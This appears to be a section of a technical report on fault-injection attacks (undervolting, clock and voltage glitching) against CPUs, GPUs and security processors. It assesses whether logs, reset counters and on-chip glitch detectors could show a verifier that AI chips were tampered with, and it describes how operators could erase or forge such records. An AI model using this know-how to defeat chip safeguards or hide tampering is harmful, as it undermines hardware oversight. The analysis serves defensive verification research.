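Raising the clock speed breaks the same timing condition as lowering the voltage. Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017) showed in *CLKscrew* that software alone could do this on a Nexus 6 phone. They used this to extract a secret key from TrustZone, the phone processor's protected area, and to make TrustZone load a program they had signed themselves, which is quite similar to making an AI chip accept altered firmware.

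The phone's cores share a voltage supply, but each has its own clock. An attacker can therefore speed up only the core running the target, while the attacking program runs on another core at a safe speed. On the Intel processors, every core got the lowered voltage, including the one running the attack. Separate clocks should make crashes less common, but the attacker still has to find the phone's limits first. According to an online summary, *CLKSCREW* found them by pushing the voltage and clock until the phone rebooted or froze.

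Two of the traces from Intel machines may be missing here. Kenjar and colleagues point out that the phone's processor had no equivalent of Intel's machine-check system, so there would be no corrected errors as a warning before the wrong results. An attack that changes only the clock can also leave the supply voltage normal throughout, so a brownout detector would not trigger, and the evidence would have to come from a record of the clock settings.

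### Graphics processors

Most AI computation runs on graphics processors (GPUs), but there is less evidence about them. In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked three consumer NVIDIA GPUs while they ran small image-recognition models. In tests on one of them, lowering only the voltage or raising only the clock very often made the GPU crash or stop responding. Changing both at once produced far more usable errors.

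Qiu and colleagues add that an attack can keep the voltage and the clock speed each within the permitted range, because the hardware did not enforce safe combinations of the two. A log that flagged only out-of-range values would miss such an attack. To detect it, the log would have to record both values at the same moment and compare them.

Errors at random moments lowered the accuracy of four models by only 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points. About ten errors aimed at the most sensitive parts of the calculation lowered average accuracy from about 98 percent to 31 percent. An operator has little reason to spoil its own models, but the experiment shows that a GPU can return badly wrong answers and keep running. The results cover accuracy and crashes but don't show how often NVIDIA's driver would have logged an Xid error.

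In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) ran an NVIDIA RTX 3090, also a consumer GPU, at its lowest stable voltage. They repeated a multiplication a billion times and compared the results bit by bit with those at normal voltage. Nearly all the wrong bits were in the mantissa, which holds a number's digits, and few were in the exponent, which sets its size. An error in the last bit of the mantissa changes a 32-bit number by about one part in ten million.

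Errors this small hardly affected the answers of a trained model. Omidi and colleagues also trained models from start to finish at reduced voltage. The models reached full accuracy on normal images and were harder to fool with deliberately altered ones, and the GPU used 34 to 39 percent less power. So a GPU can make arithmetic errors throughout a training run without crashing. The power savings give honest operators a reason to run chips close to their limit, so a verifier could not treat every sign of low voltage as an attack.

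One wrong bit in the middle of a cryptographic calculation ruins the result, whereas small errors in a neural network tend to disappear because it adds up so many numbers. With one common way of computing signatures, a single faulty signature can be enough to calculate the private key, as Murdock and colleagues demonstrated on an enclave. A voltage that doesn't harm training might therefore still endanger a safeguard that runs on the same chip. It is unknown whether this would happen on a GPU, since Omidi and colleagues tested only the arithmetic used in neural networks.

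A search found no studies since 2025 that undervolted data-center GPUs or other data-center accelerators. The nearest substitute, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), simulated a different kind of fault in a data-center GPU, where a point in the circuit is stuck at 0 or 1, as after a manufacturing defect. The simulations covered 63 small test programs and took more than three million hours of simulator time.

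Of the cases in which a program finished with wrong data and no warning, only 1.01 percent contained an infinity or the marker for "not a number", which software can easily spot. The rest looked like ordinary numbers. Fewer than 40 percent of the bit-flip events involved a single bit. Low voltage delays signals rather than holding them at one value, so these percentages may not apply to undervolting. But they suggest that wrong results from a data-center GPU are unlikely to be obvious.

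### Attacks that cause no crash

The most useful counts for a verifier come from *PMFault*. In each of 253 tests, Chen and Oswald gradually lowered the Xeon's voltage while an enclave computed a signature, and stopped when the signature came out wrong.

| Outcome | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong signature that revealed the private key | 66 | 26% |
| Wrong signature that did not | 128 | 51% |
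| No wrong signature, possibly a crash | 59 | 23% |

Chen and Oswald do not say how many of the 59 tests without a fault ended in a crash. Their equipment rebooted the server after each crash. Even if all 59 tests ended in crashes, there was less than one crash per useful fault, whereas attacks on AMD's security processors took several hundred resets per success. The whole series took 545 minutes, or about eight minutes per useful fault.

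If the tests are independent, an attacker who needs only one private key has a chance of 66 / (66 + 59), or about 53 percent, of getting it before any possible crash. So at least half of such campaigns would cause no crash. The figure comes from one server board and one signature program. It excludes any crashes during the attack's development, but those could have happened on another machine. A verifier who only counts resets would have little chance of noticing such an attack.

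Corrected machine-check errors are more promising as evidence of an attack. On Intel's processors they begin at a higher voltage than the silent errors, so the attacker has to pass through the range that produces them. Their number should depend on how long the voltage stays low. Hours of undervolting could produce many, while a 20-microsecond dip might produce none. The error records are also useful only if the attacker cannot delete them, and in nearly all of these attacks the attacker fully controls the operating system that normally collects them.

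Undervolting can also corrupt a chip's reports. Murdock and colleagues used it to fault the SGX instruction that an enclave uses to identify itself to another on the same machine, which then produced incorrect authentication codes. A chip that reported to its verifier while undervolted might also send an invalid report, which would at least give the verifier a reason to investigate. The attacker can avoid this by restoring the normal voltage before the chip has to report.

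The most common outcome in the table, a wrong signature that was no use to the attacker, left no trace because nothing checked the signature. The enclave could have checked it. Murdock and colleagues recommend verifying each signature before releasing it, and Chen and colleagues suggest running vulnerable instructions twice and comparing the results. In their experience, the same fault is very unlikely to occur twice in quick succession. If a safeguard on an AI chip did this and counted the mismatches, it could record many of the errors that the processor's own error registers miss. This would take extra computing time, which should matter little for an occasional licence check but a great deal for a training run.

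## Which ordinary records capture resets, machine checks and voltage faults?

Servers already record many of their own failures so that operators can find broken parts. A verifier could use these records without waiting for a new chip, though nobody designed them to catch an attacker who owns the machine. Their value depends on how early in startup recording begins, whether the records survive a power loss, and who can erase them.

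| Record | Written by | Works from | Survives power loss? | Who can clear or change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-check registers | Processor hardware | Power-up | No, but they survive a warm reset | Firmware and operating system |
| Boot error record | Startup firmware | The next start that gets far enough | Only if software saves a copy | Firmware and operating system |
| Reset-reason register (AMD) | Hardware that manages power and resets | Standby power | Probably only while standby power lasts | Firmware and operating system |
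| BMC event log | BMC | BMC startup, with the main processor still off | Yes | The operator's administrators |
| Regulator status bits | Voltage regulator | When the regulator has power | No, though some models save a copy | BMC, or anything else on the same bus |
| System log, including Xid errors | Operating system and GPU driver | When each has loaded | Yes, once on disk | The operator's administrators |
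| GPU's stored error history | GPU and its driver | When the driver has started the GPU | Yes | Administrators can reset some counts |

### Machine-check registers

A processor's error registers are grouped into banks, each belonging to one part of the chip. AMD's *Processor Programming Reference* (2020) for its Zen 2 server chips lists banks for each core's instruction decoder and floating-point unit, the shared cache, the memory controllers and the security processor, among others. The Berlin team glitched three chips, one of which was a Zen 2.

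When the hardware detects an error, it records it in a machine-check bank, even during power-up, before any software is monitoring for errors. The record survives a warm reset but is erased by a cold one, so AMD instructs firmware to check for leftover errors after a warm reset and save them for later diagnosis. Intel's processors work in much the same way.

Intel says in *MCA Enhancements in Intel Xeon Processors* that machine-check banks can log only a very limited amount. On the AMD chips, a bank normally holds the details of one error. If another error occurs before software clears the first, the hardware sets an overflow flag, which shows that at least one error went unrecorded but not how many.

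Severe errors also overwrite milder ones. In undervolting, corrected errors tend to appear before the crash. If the crash involves an uncorrectable error in the same bank, that error replaces the corrected one, leaving only the overflow flag as a hint of what came before. To keep the earlier errors, the operating system has to copy them out while the machine is still running. AMD's *ACPI v6.5 Porting Guide* (2024) for its Zen 5 server chips gives a polling interval of five seconds. With one entry per bank per poll, the log can gain at most 720 entries per bank in an hour, however many errors occur.

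On the Zen 2 chips, a counter in the bank can count certain types of error up to 4,095, where it stops. A warm reset preserves the count, while a cold reset sets it to zero. Every reset switches counting off until software turns it on again.

Privileged software, such as the operating system, can clear the banks at any time, and must do so in normal use to make room for the next error. It can also fill them with invented errors. AMD provides a mode for this for testing error-handling code. Firmware can lock the error counters against changes by the operating system, but under the manual's access rules the test mode overrides the lock. Firmware can also stop the hardware from logging chosen types of error.

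### Boot error records

If a machine fails so badly that the operating system can't respond, the firmware may still be able to record the error at the next start. It collects any error data it can find, for example from machine-check banks that survived a warm reset, and puts it in an area of memory. It then passes the location to the operating system in the Boot Error Record Table, which is part of ACPI, a standard for passing hardware information from firmware to operating systems.

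According to a comment in OpenBMC's copy of the Linux source code, the table reports unhandled errors from the previous boot. It covers cases where the firmware or a management controller deliberately reset the machine, or where the machine crashed without warning.

The table is only 48 bytes long and mostly contains identifying information, plus the length and address of the area that holds the errors. That area is ordinary memory, so the record is lost at the next power loss unless the operating system has copied it to disk. The original entry in the machine-check bank may also be gone by then. The ACPI standard, in the UEFI Forum's *Error Source Discovery*, includes a setting for whether the operating system should clear each bank at startup, and AMD sets it to "clear", so after a normal start the only surviving copy of an error may be a line in a log file.

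### The reason for the last reset

AMD's recent processors also record the reason for the last reset in a register. Since a 2025 change titled *x86/CPU/AMD*, Linux has read this register at startup on Zen chips and printed the reason in the system log. Possible reasons include a parity error (a failed check bit) and a failed handshake between two parts of the chip during a warm reset. The kernel's debugging guide, *Documentation/arch/x86/amd-debugging*, groups the reasons into six classes and gives a software-requested reset as an example.

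The register can mislead a verifier who is looking for glitches. According to a later change, also titled *x86/CPU/AMD*, some rare resets started by hardware do not update the register at all, and some of its bits stay set until software clears them. A user could therefore see the reason for an old reset and spend a long time looking for a fault unrelated to the latest reset. Linux now clears the reasons after reading them.

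Rong Zhang, who submitted that change, ran into the problem on a faulty device. The register stayed unchanged after resets caused by a drop in supply voltage, probably because of a broken power supply or regulator. This report covers only one device and may not apply to servers. But glitching attacks also produce voltage drops, so the register may be least reliable for resets caused by an attack.

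On AMD's Zen 5 server chips, the firmware can provide a second copy of the reset reason in another ACPI table, the Platform Health Assessment Table. AMD's reason codes include cold reset, warm reset, unexpected reset, fault, overheating and loss of power. A separate field gives the source of the reset, such as hardware, firmware or software.

In June 2026, Nayak's *ACPI, x86/cpu/amd* proposed that Linux read this copy where it exists, because on some machines the firmware uses up the register's contents before Linux starts. The Zen 5 system Nayak tested had the copy, but the Zen 4 system did not. Linux can't clear the copy, so the same reset reason would appear again if an administrator started a new Linux kernel without resetting the machine.

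Zhang described the voltage-drop problem in a reply to this proposal. Nayak answered that AMD was still checking whether the table mirrors the register. If it does, the table would contain the same outdated reasons.

Neither the register nor the table counts anything. After 500 resets, they hold at most the reason for the last one.

### The BMC and the voltage regulators

The BMC's log typically records out-of-range temperatures and voltages, failed power supplies, processor errors and restarts. Under IPMI, a long-established standard for server management, the log is kept in non-volatile storage, so it survives a power loss. The standard also defines one command to clear the log and another to add an entry, so that other software on the server can report events.

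A BMC typically samples most of its voltage sensors about once a second. It could detect a voltage that stays low for minutes, but it would almost certainly miss a dip of 20 microseconds, the shortest that Chen and colleagues produced. It might detect the restart that follows.

The regulators respond much faster. Many server regulators follow the PMBus standard and set status bits when their output voltage, current or temperature crosses a limit. The bits normally stay set until something clears them or the regulator loses power. Some models also save a snapshot of the fault in non-volatile memory. A status bit records only that a fault occurred, so one undervoltage fault and a thousand look the same unless the BMC reads and clears the bit between faults.

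Whether a regulator registers an attack as a fault depends on how the attack is carried out. Many regulators compare their output with the voltage they were commanded to supply. If the attacker pulls the voltage down from outside, the output falls below that target, and the regulator may set a fault bit if the drop lasts long enough. If the attacker instead sends the regulator a command, as Chen and colleagues did, the lower voltage becomes the target, so the output matches it and there is no fault to report.

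The PMBus command that clears the fault bits travels over the same kind of connection that Chen and Oswald used to undervolt a server, so a similar attacker could probably erase the traces too.

### Xid errors and the GPU's own memory

NVIDIA's driver runs on the host computer, so it can report an Xid error after the GPU has stopped responding, as long as the host keeps running. The well-known "fallen off the bus" Xid error means that the host can no longer reach the GPU. Undervolting might well put a GPU in this state, but so might a loose connection or a failing power supply. Whether such an error suggests an attack therefore depends heavily on how often these errors occur in ordinary data centers.

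The driver reports Xid errors only while it is loaded, and the records last only as long as the host's log. If the whole server crashes, the final messages may never reach the disk. Many data centers send their logs to a separate machine as they write them. This protects the logs from a crash but not from the operator, who also runs that machine.

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs also keep an error history in the InfoROM, a small non-volatile memory on the board. The history includes lifetime counts of memory errors and a list of faulty memory rows that the GPU has replaced with spares. It stays with the GPU when the board moves to another server. An administrator can reset the error counts with NVIDIA's standard management tool, but the list of replaced rows is meant to be permanent.

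The history mostly covers memory errors, which limits its use against glitching. The GPU's main memory has its own power supply, so lowering the processor's voltage would not necessarily disturb it. Memories inside the processor, such as caches, are more likely to show errors, and the GPU counts those too. But the counts don't include wrong results from the arithmetic circuits, or hangs that happen before the GPU can save anything.

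### A processor that crashes under load

Suppose a server processor is running at full load when its supply voltage drops too low, and an uncorrectable cache error brings the machine down. The cache's machine-check bank records the error, and the processor raises a machine-check exception. If the operating system still works well enough, it logs a last message. After a warm reset, the firmware copies the bank's entry into the boot error record, and Linux prints it during startup together with the reason for the reset. In the meantime, the BMC has probably logged a processor error and a restart.

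The records show which part of the chip failed, roughly when, and how the machine restarted, but not what caused the failure. A machine-check entry contains no voltage reading, and a worn-out chip or a bad regulator could produce the same entries as an attack.

The crash may also leave much less evidence. Kenjar and colleagues found that at high clock speeds the processor may crash without raising a machine-check exception. The banks may then be empty. If the machine freezes and somebody cuts the power to restart it, the cold reset erases any entries in the banks. On some servers, the BMC can read the banks over its own link before the reset. Otherwise, the only evidence left is a gap in the system log and a few lines in the BMC's log.

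If a GPU crashes while the host keeps running, the driver logs an Xid error, the job running on the GPU fails, and then an administrator or an automatic process resets the GPU. If the failure involved a memory error and the GPU saved it, the error also appears in the GPU's stored history. The main processor's machine-check banks may be empty because the main processor had no fault.

In both cases, most of the recording equipment was running when the failure happened, so several records cover the same event. A verifier who could trust those records would have a good chance of noticing a series of such crashes.

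### Hundreds of resets before any firmware loads

The Berlin team's attack on the Zen 2 chip's security processor took an average of 578 attempts per success, and the main cores never started in the failed attempts.

Most of the layers therefore record nothing. The startup firmware doesn't run, so nothing collects errors for the boot error record. The operating system doesn't run, so nothing reads the machine-check banks or prints the reason for the reset. In the same attack on an AI chip, the GPU driver would have no working GPU to communicate with and might not be loaded, and the GPU couldn't update its stored history.

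The security processor has its own machine-check bank, but the bank is unlikely to help. It mainly records failed check bits in the processor's memories. A processor that correctly rejects a false key has detected no hardware error, and a glitch can make it skip an instruction without disturbing any check bits. Even if all 578 attempts caused recordable errors, they would leave only one entry and an overflow flag, and one cold reset would erase both.

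The reset-reason register would show only one of the 578 resets, if it was updated at all. When an attempt succeeds, the attacker's code runs before anything else can read these registers, and it can probably clear them.

The remaining records are those of the BMC and the regulators. The BMC runs throughout the attack and might detect that the processor keeps resetting or that startup never progresses. Whether it logs every such reset depends on how the manufacturer connected and programmed it, and on whether the reset came through the BMC or from the attacker's own equipment. Log space is also limited. A hypothetical log with room for 1,000 entries, at two entries per reset, would be full after 500 resets, before the average attack on the Zen 2 chip succeeds. Depending on the model, the BMC would then stop logging or overwrite the oldest entries. A full log would look unusual, but only if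 the attacker left it that way. The regulators could also set a fault bit if the attack met one of their fault conditions.

A permanent counter inside the chip would suit this case much better, provided that it worked from the moment the chip left reset. Such counts are practical, as ordinary solid-state drives already keep lifetime totals of power-ons and of power losses without a proper shutdown. An investigator can learn little about the processor from those totals, because an attacker can reset the processor without touching the drive's power, or remove the drive.

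If the security processor updated its reset counter only after checking the firmware, it would miss failed glitch attempts that never reached that step. If it updated the counter first, an attacker could try to glitch that step too, or cut the power before the new value was stored. The safest arrangement is probably for separate hardware to update the counter and hold the processor in reset until it has confirmed the new value. This would add a short delay to every start, and the storage would have to withstand many thousands of updates. The counter would also include resets from ordinary maintenance, whereas a purpose-built glitch detector is designed to detect the disturbance itself.

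### Records in the operator's hands

The operator controls almost every part that writes, stores or passes on these records. An operator who wants to hide a campaign can clear the BMC's log, delete lines from the system log, reset the GPU's error counts, or install firmware that never collects errors. Some records are harder to change than others, but that helps little if the operator's software delivers them. Linux can't clear the copy of the reset reason in the Platform Health Assessment Table, but a modified Linux can still report a different reason to the verifier. Machine-check registers have the same weakness, because software has to read them before anyone else can see their contents.

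Many of these records are stored in the server rather than with the AI chip, so the operator can also avoid them by removing the chip before attacking it. If the operator glitches the chip on a laboratory board and then puts it back, the server's BMC shows a period of maintenance but none of the resets. Only a record stored with the chip would still include them.

An operator could also attribute blank records to routine practice. Linux clears the reset reason at every start, firmware and operating systems clear machine-check banks, and administrators empty full event logs. Logs can also go missing when a disk fails or a board is replaced. A verifier could not conclude from blank or missing records that anyone had hidden something.

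An incriminating record is more trustworthy than a clean one, because an operator has little reason to invent evidence against itself. If a BMC log shows 600 unexplained restarts in one night, they probably happened. Such records could expose a careless operator, or an employee who attacks the chips without the operator's knowledge and has no access to the BMC. But a careful operator might leave the restarts in the log and add false entries about a failing power supply to explain them.

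A verifier can also compare the records with each other. Suppose a chip's own counter, which the operator can't change, shows 600 resets since last week, while the BMC's log shows two. The difference wouldn't prove that an attack took place, but the operator would have to explain it. To hide it, the operator would have to invent hundreds of restarts that fit the system log, the power readings and the work the chip was supposed to be doing at the time. This works only if the operator can't change at least one of the records and that record reaches the verifier unaltered. If the verifier is remote, the chip must sign that record.

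## Can on-chip glitch detectors record an attempt directly?

Unlike a reset counter, a glitch detector responds to the disturbance itself. Several commercial chips contain glitch detectors, but they are mainly meant to stop an attack before it does damage, and any record of the attempt is a by-product.

### Voltage comparators

The simplest detector compares the supply voltage with a fixed threshold. Nordic Semiconductor's *Glitch detector*, from the datasheet for a family of wireless chips, describes one that resets the chip when the supply or internal voltage drops below a safe level. It works much like a brownout detector. According to MITRE's *Hardware Mitigations for Fault Injection*, brownout detectors make the attack harder, but attackers can get past them by tuning a glitch carefully.

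A comparator that detects very short glitches needs a steady reference even while its own supply voltage is jumping. A granted US patent describes one solution (USPTO, 2025). A capacitor passes sudden changes in the supply voltage but blocks its steady level, and a resistor pulls the resulting signal back to zero between changes. This signal feeds a second circuit, which the glitch barely affects because it runs on a filtered copy of the supply. If the signal is strong enough, the circuit switches and a latch stores the event.

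The patent's claim covers sudden rises in voltage, and a mirrored version could presumably catch sudden drops. Neither would detect an attacker lowering the voltage gradually, because the capacitor blocks slow changes. A detector with a fixed threshold catches slow undervolting if the threshold is above the voltage the attacker needs.

### Replica circuits

A replica circuit checks whether signals arrive on time, instead of measuring the voltage. It contains a chain of gates that is slightly slower than the slowest path in the real logic. At one clock edge, a flip-flop sends a new value through both the chain and a direct wire. At the next edge, a second flip-flop stores whether the two values agree. If the value in the chain is late, they differ and the circuit signals an error.

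The invented 1 GHz chip from the introduction has a slowest path of 800 picoseconds at 0.90 volts and starts to make errors just below 0.85 volts. A replica with a delay of 840 picoseconds at 0.90 volts would fail at about 0.87 volts, roughly 20 millivolts before the chip's first wrong result. The same replica would also detect clock glitches, because it would signal an error in any clock cycle shorter than 940 picoseconds, while the real logic fails below 900.

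### One power domain watching another

A detector that shares a power supply with the logic it protects may fail at the same moment. Some chips therefore put the detector in a separate power domain, a part of the chip with its own supply. The sensor logic in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, runs on an always-on supply, according to the *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*. It reports whether the main supply, which feeds the processor and most of the memory, is working properly.

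The separation is only partial because the chip generates both supplies from the same external one. "Always-on" means on only while the board delivers power, and the attacker may control the board.

| Detector | Short voltage dip | Long undervolting | Clock glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-threshold comparator | If it is deep and long enough | If the voltage falls below the threshold | No |
| Capacitor-coupled comparator | If it is sharp enough | Only if the voltage drops suddenly | No |
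| Replica circuit | If it delays the test signal enough | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor in another power domain | If the monitor keeps working | If the voltage falls below the threshold | No |

Any of these detectors can miss an electromagnetic pulse from a small coil above the chip if the pulse does not reach the detector's location.

### Intel's management engine

Intel built a replica circuit into the chipset of its 12th-generation Core desktop and laptop processors. InfoconDB's *Fault-Injection Detection Circuits* (2022), the abstract of a talk Intel engineers gave that August, describes this as Intel's first active detection of fault injection in high-volume products. The circuit protects the management engine, a small separate processor that holds the computer's root of trust. Intel originally developed the circuit to track voltage droops, temperature and ageing so that chips could run more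 efficiently.

Most of the effort went into calibrating the detector. Nemiroff and Tokunaga explain in *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection* (2022) that Intel first determines the voltage at which the management engine's circuits fail at a fixed clock speed. This voltage is the same for the whole product, but the replica's delay differs from chip to chip. During manufacturing, a tester therefore measures each chip's replica at normal voltage, subtracts a constant to get the delay setting that corresponds to the failure voltage, and stores that setting permanently in the chip's fuses.

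In the first round of tests, the replica missed some glitches. The engineers had assumed too low a failure voltage, so the replica was not slow enough to fail first. Increasing the delay setting on a test chip from 84 to 92 widened the range of glitches it detected. The engineers then corrected the assumed failure voltage for the whole product. In the second round, newly calibrated chips detected attacks at every glitch length and produced no false triggers.

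Nemiroff and Tokunaga don't report how many chips they tested for false triggers or for how long, so the result can't be turned into a rate. As a rule of thumb, zero events in n trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n. If the test had covered 100 chips for a week, the true rate could have been as high as about one false trigger per 233 chip-days.

Riscure, a security laboratory, then attacked several of the chips with clock, voltage and electromagnetic glitches. It could not complete an attack on the management engine, and the countermeasures detected every glitch that caused a fault. This is good evidence that the detector works, although Intel paid for the test.

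Intel says the circuit can be calibrated so that only an attack could cause the timing errors it detects. If so, a single trigger would be more informative to a verifier than hundreds of ordinary resets. But the calibration only places the threshold outside the management engine's normal operating range, and a failing power supply could probably push the voltage outside that range too. A trigger is therefore strong evidence of an abnormal disturbance but weaker evidence of an attack.

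The circuit does not detect an attack that raises the voltage and the clock speed together, because the higher voltage speeds up the test signal, which offsets the shorter time each clock cycle allows it. The circuit also loses power whenever the management engine does.

When the detector triggers, it resets the management engine and leaves the rest of the chipset running. The presentation does not describe a lasting count of these resets. The computer may keep working normally, so the operating system might not record anything either.

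### Four detectors in a one-dollar microcontroller

The best public test of glitch detectors involves the RP2350, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi introduced in August 2024 and sells for about a dollar. The chip has four detectors in different places. According to IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures*, each detector compares two latches that should always hold the same value. If a glitch flips only one latch, the mismatch triggers the detector. One latch also receives its feedback with a delay, so a glitch that flips both should produce a mismatch one clock cycle later.

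When an armed detector triggers, it resets the processor. One register shows which of the four detectors have triggered, and a flag in another shows that a glitch detector caused the reset. Embassy's *Struct GlitchDetector*, the documentation for a programming library, adds that a later trigger does not erase an earlier one. But each detector has only one flag, so the record does not show how many times it has triggered.

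IOActive, a security company, glitched the chip while it ran a simple loop, and counted an attempt as successful if it disturbed the loop without triggering any detector. The detectors have four sensitivity levels.

| Sensitivity | Highest rate of undetected successes |
|---|---|
| Level 0 | almost 14% |
| Level 1 | about as high as level 0 |
| Level 2 | almost 7% |
| Level 3 | about 0.00016%, or 1 in 625,000 |

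The detectors never triggered at the two lowest levels. At the highest, nearly every glitch that disturbed the loop triggered all four. IOActive could make about 30 attempts a second, so even at a success rate of one in 625,000, a success took less than six hours on average. The test conditions strongly favored the attacker. For instance, the loop repeated the vulnerable instruction every few clock cycles, whereas a firmware check happens once per start. IOActive estimates that a real attack with the same technique might take several months if the software had its own countermeasures.

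Raspberry Pi also offered a prize for extracting a secret from the chip. Nobody won it in the first month, so the company extended the deadline and doubled the prize to $20,000. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company announced four winning entries in January 2025. One disturbed a power supply that the detectors do not monitor, one used an ordinary voltage glitch, one used a laser, and IOActive's used an ion beam to read the memory. Hextree, a security firm hired by Raspberry Pi to evaluate the chip, also found an attack that uses electromagnetic pulses.

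Hextree also tested the detectors at their highest sensitivity, where they caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to make an attack feasible with some effort. Raspberry Pi has since lowered its estimate of how well its glitch detection works.

Two of the reasons for the failures would also apply to other chips. Muench, Cullen and colleagues report in *Security through Transparency* (2025) that Raspberry Pi had calibrated the detectors for the chip's normal clock speed, while one of the startup programs runs on a slower clock. Each detector also measures at only one place, so an electromagnetic pulse aimed elsewhere can cause a fault that none of them detects. Both problems could be worse on AI chips, which change their clock speed and voltage all the time and are hundreds of times larger than a microcontroller.

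A revised version of the RP2350 went on sale in 2025. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, it blocks every attack from the first challenge except the ion-beam one. The fixes changed the boot ROM and the circuits around the secret memory, and Raspberry Pi lists no changes to the glitch detectors. A second challenge concerned attacks that measure the chip's power consumption during decryption, so it did not test glitch detection.

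### OpenTitan's alerts and crash records

OpenTitan does more to preserve detections. When a sensor triggers, it signals the event over a pair of wires, and a circuit called the sensor control accepts the event if either wire is active. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for this circuit, software sets in advance whether each type of event is recoverable or fatal. The sensor control records a recoverable event once and acknowledges it. It never acknowledges a fatal event, so the alert repeats until the chip takes action.

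The alert then goes to the alert handler, which the designers built on the assumption that an attacker may already have taken over or frozen the processor. The handler's own *Theory of Operation* describes these steps:

1. The handler assigns the alert to one of four classes and interrupts the processor.
2. A counter for that class goes up by one. It holds 16 bits and stops at its maximum of 65,535.
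3. If the count passes a set threshold, or the processor doesn't respond to the interrupt in time, the handler starts an escalation with up to four stages.
4. Each stage triggers a stronger response, for example wiping the secret keys and finally resetting the chip.

The handler also tests its connections to the sensors at random intervals of a few microseconds. If an attacker cuts or blocks a connection, the missing answer triggers a separate alert.

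During an escalation, the alert handler freezes a snapshot of its state, including the alerts that triggered and the four counters. OpenTitan's *Reset Manager HWIP Technical Specification* describes a circuit in the always-on domain that keeps this snapshot through the reset so that software can read it after the restart. The reset manager also records why the chip restarted. OpenTitan's *Registers* lists separate flags for a glitch on the main supply and an escalation by the alert handler, whereas many chips would report either one only as a hardware reset.

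This is much more informative than a single flag, but it was designed for debugging and has several limits that a hostile owner could exploit. The reset manager keeps only the latest snapshot. Software can clear the reset-reason flags. A full power-on reset erases everything in the always-on domain. Every reset also disables snapshot capture until software re-enables it, so a glitch early in the next boot would probably leave no snapshot.

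OpenTitan's sensor specification describes a way around some of these limits. The boot code should check all sensor alerts before it starts any other software. For each alert type, the manufacturer can choose one of four responses: ignore the event, clear it and continue, halt, or log the event in non-volatile storage and then halt. The last option would leave a record that survives a power loss. However, an attacker could also glitch the boot code that writes this record, and the specification recommends fault-injection protection for the step that chooses the response.

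### Load steps in AI chips

A glitch detector has to be sensitive enough to catch attacks without triggering during normal operation. Intel warns that a replica circuit set too aggressively would flag the ordinary voltage droops of a working processor. The management engine is a small processor with a limited range of work, so its voltage should be fairly predictable. An AI chip's supply is much noisier. When thousands of cores finish waiting for data and start multiplying at once, the current can jump by hundreds of amperes, and the voltage sags until the regulator compensates.

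The size of the sag is roughly the change in current multiplied by the impedance of the power supply network, which is its resistance to fast changes in current. If the invented chip suddenly draws 500 more amperes through an impedance of 70 millionths of an ohm, the voltage falls by 35 millivolts, from 0.900 to 0.865 volts. The real logic still works because it fails only below 0.849 volts, but a replica may fail.

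| Replica delay at 0.90 V | Triggers below | Margin before the real logic fails | Triggers on this load step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 ps | 0.869 V | 20 mV | Yes |
| 825 ps | 0.862 V | 13 mV | No |
| 810 ps | 0.854 V | 5 mV | No |

The 810-picosecond replica avoids the false trigger but has a margin of only 5 millivolts. On one of the Intel processors that Kenjar and colleagues undervolted, the cores began to fail at voltages 5 to 10 millivolts apart. With that spread, a replica next to a core that tolerates lower voltages could fail to trigger while a less tolerant core elsewhere on the chip was already making errors.

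A designer could also make the detector ignore brief dips, on the assumption that the regulator will correct them. But a filter that removed most load steps would probably remove many attacks too, because the two can last for similar lengths of time.

The easiest solution is probably to give the security processor its own supply and put the detector there. The heavy calculations would then disturb the detector much less, and it could be set almost as tightly as Intel's. It would cover the firmware check and the chip's keys, but it would not detect an attacker undervolting the main cores to corrupt a safeguard that runs on them.

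None of the chips described here is an AI accelerator. Intel's detector is in a PC chipset, Raspberry Pi's and Nordic's are in microcontrollers, and OpenTitan is a design for a separate security chip. These examples show which detectors manufacturers can build, but not which ones NVIDIA or AMD include in their data-center products. They also don't show how many manufacturers add detectors to Caliptra, an open design for a security processor inside data-center chips. NVIDIA has said that all Tegra chips after the X2 have countermeasures, but Tegra is a different product line, and the countermeasures may not include detectors.

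### Detectors that keep a count

A reset is a good response for a manufacturer because it stops the attempt before the wrong result can be used. It does little for a verifier, because the attacker can try again within seconds and the reset looks like any other from outside.

A lasting count would be useful even if the detector missed many glitches. The attacker needs only one success, but has to avoid the detector on every attempt before it too. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the detector notices it with probability d, whether or not it succeeds. The attacker stays unnoticed only if an undetected success comes before the first detection. The chance of that is

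p(1 − d) / (p + d − pd)

With the Berlin team's final success rate on AMD's Zen 3 chip, p = 0.00129, this gives the following results.

| Share of attempts that the detector notices | Campaigns that succeed with a count of zero |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 56% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.13% |

A detector that caught only one glitch in ten would therefore record at least one attempt in nearly 99 percent of these campaigns. The RP2350's detectors at their highest setting could catch a much larger share of glitches. IOActive needed an average of 625,000 attempts per success. If only one in a hundred of those had triggered a detector, a permanent counter would have reached about 6,250.

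The formula assumes that the detector has the same chance of detecting each attempt, but a skilled attacker would try to lower that chance. IOActive found that software can read the RP2350's detectors without arming them, and considers this very useful for tuning glitches. An attacker could do this on a spare chip to find glitches that the detectors tend to miss. If the attacker disturbs a supply that the detectors don't monitor, d is close to zero from the start, and the count stays at zero however many attempts fail.

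Storing the count is difficult because the detector triggers when the power is least reliable. When OpenTitan's external supply fails, for example, the chip stops its main clocks and blocks access to its flash memory to prevent corruption. A detector would have to set a flag in the always-on domain, and the chip would write the permanent record at its next start. An attacker could erase the flag by cutting the power completely before then. A small capacitor might prevent this by keeping the flag's circuit running until the chip had stored the event, if the attacker could not reach the capacitor.

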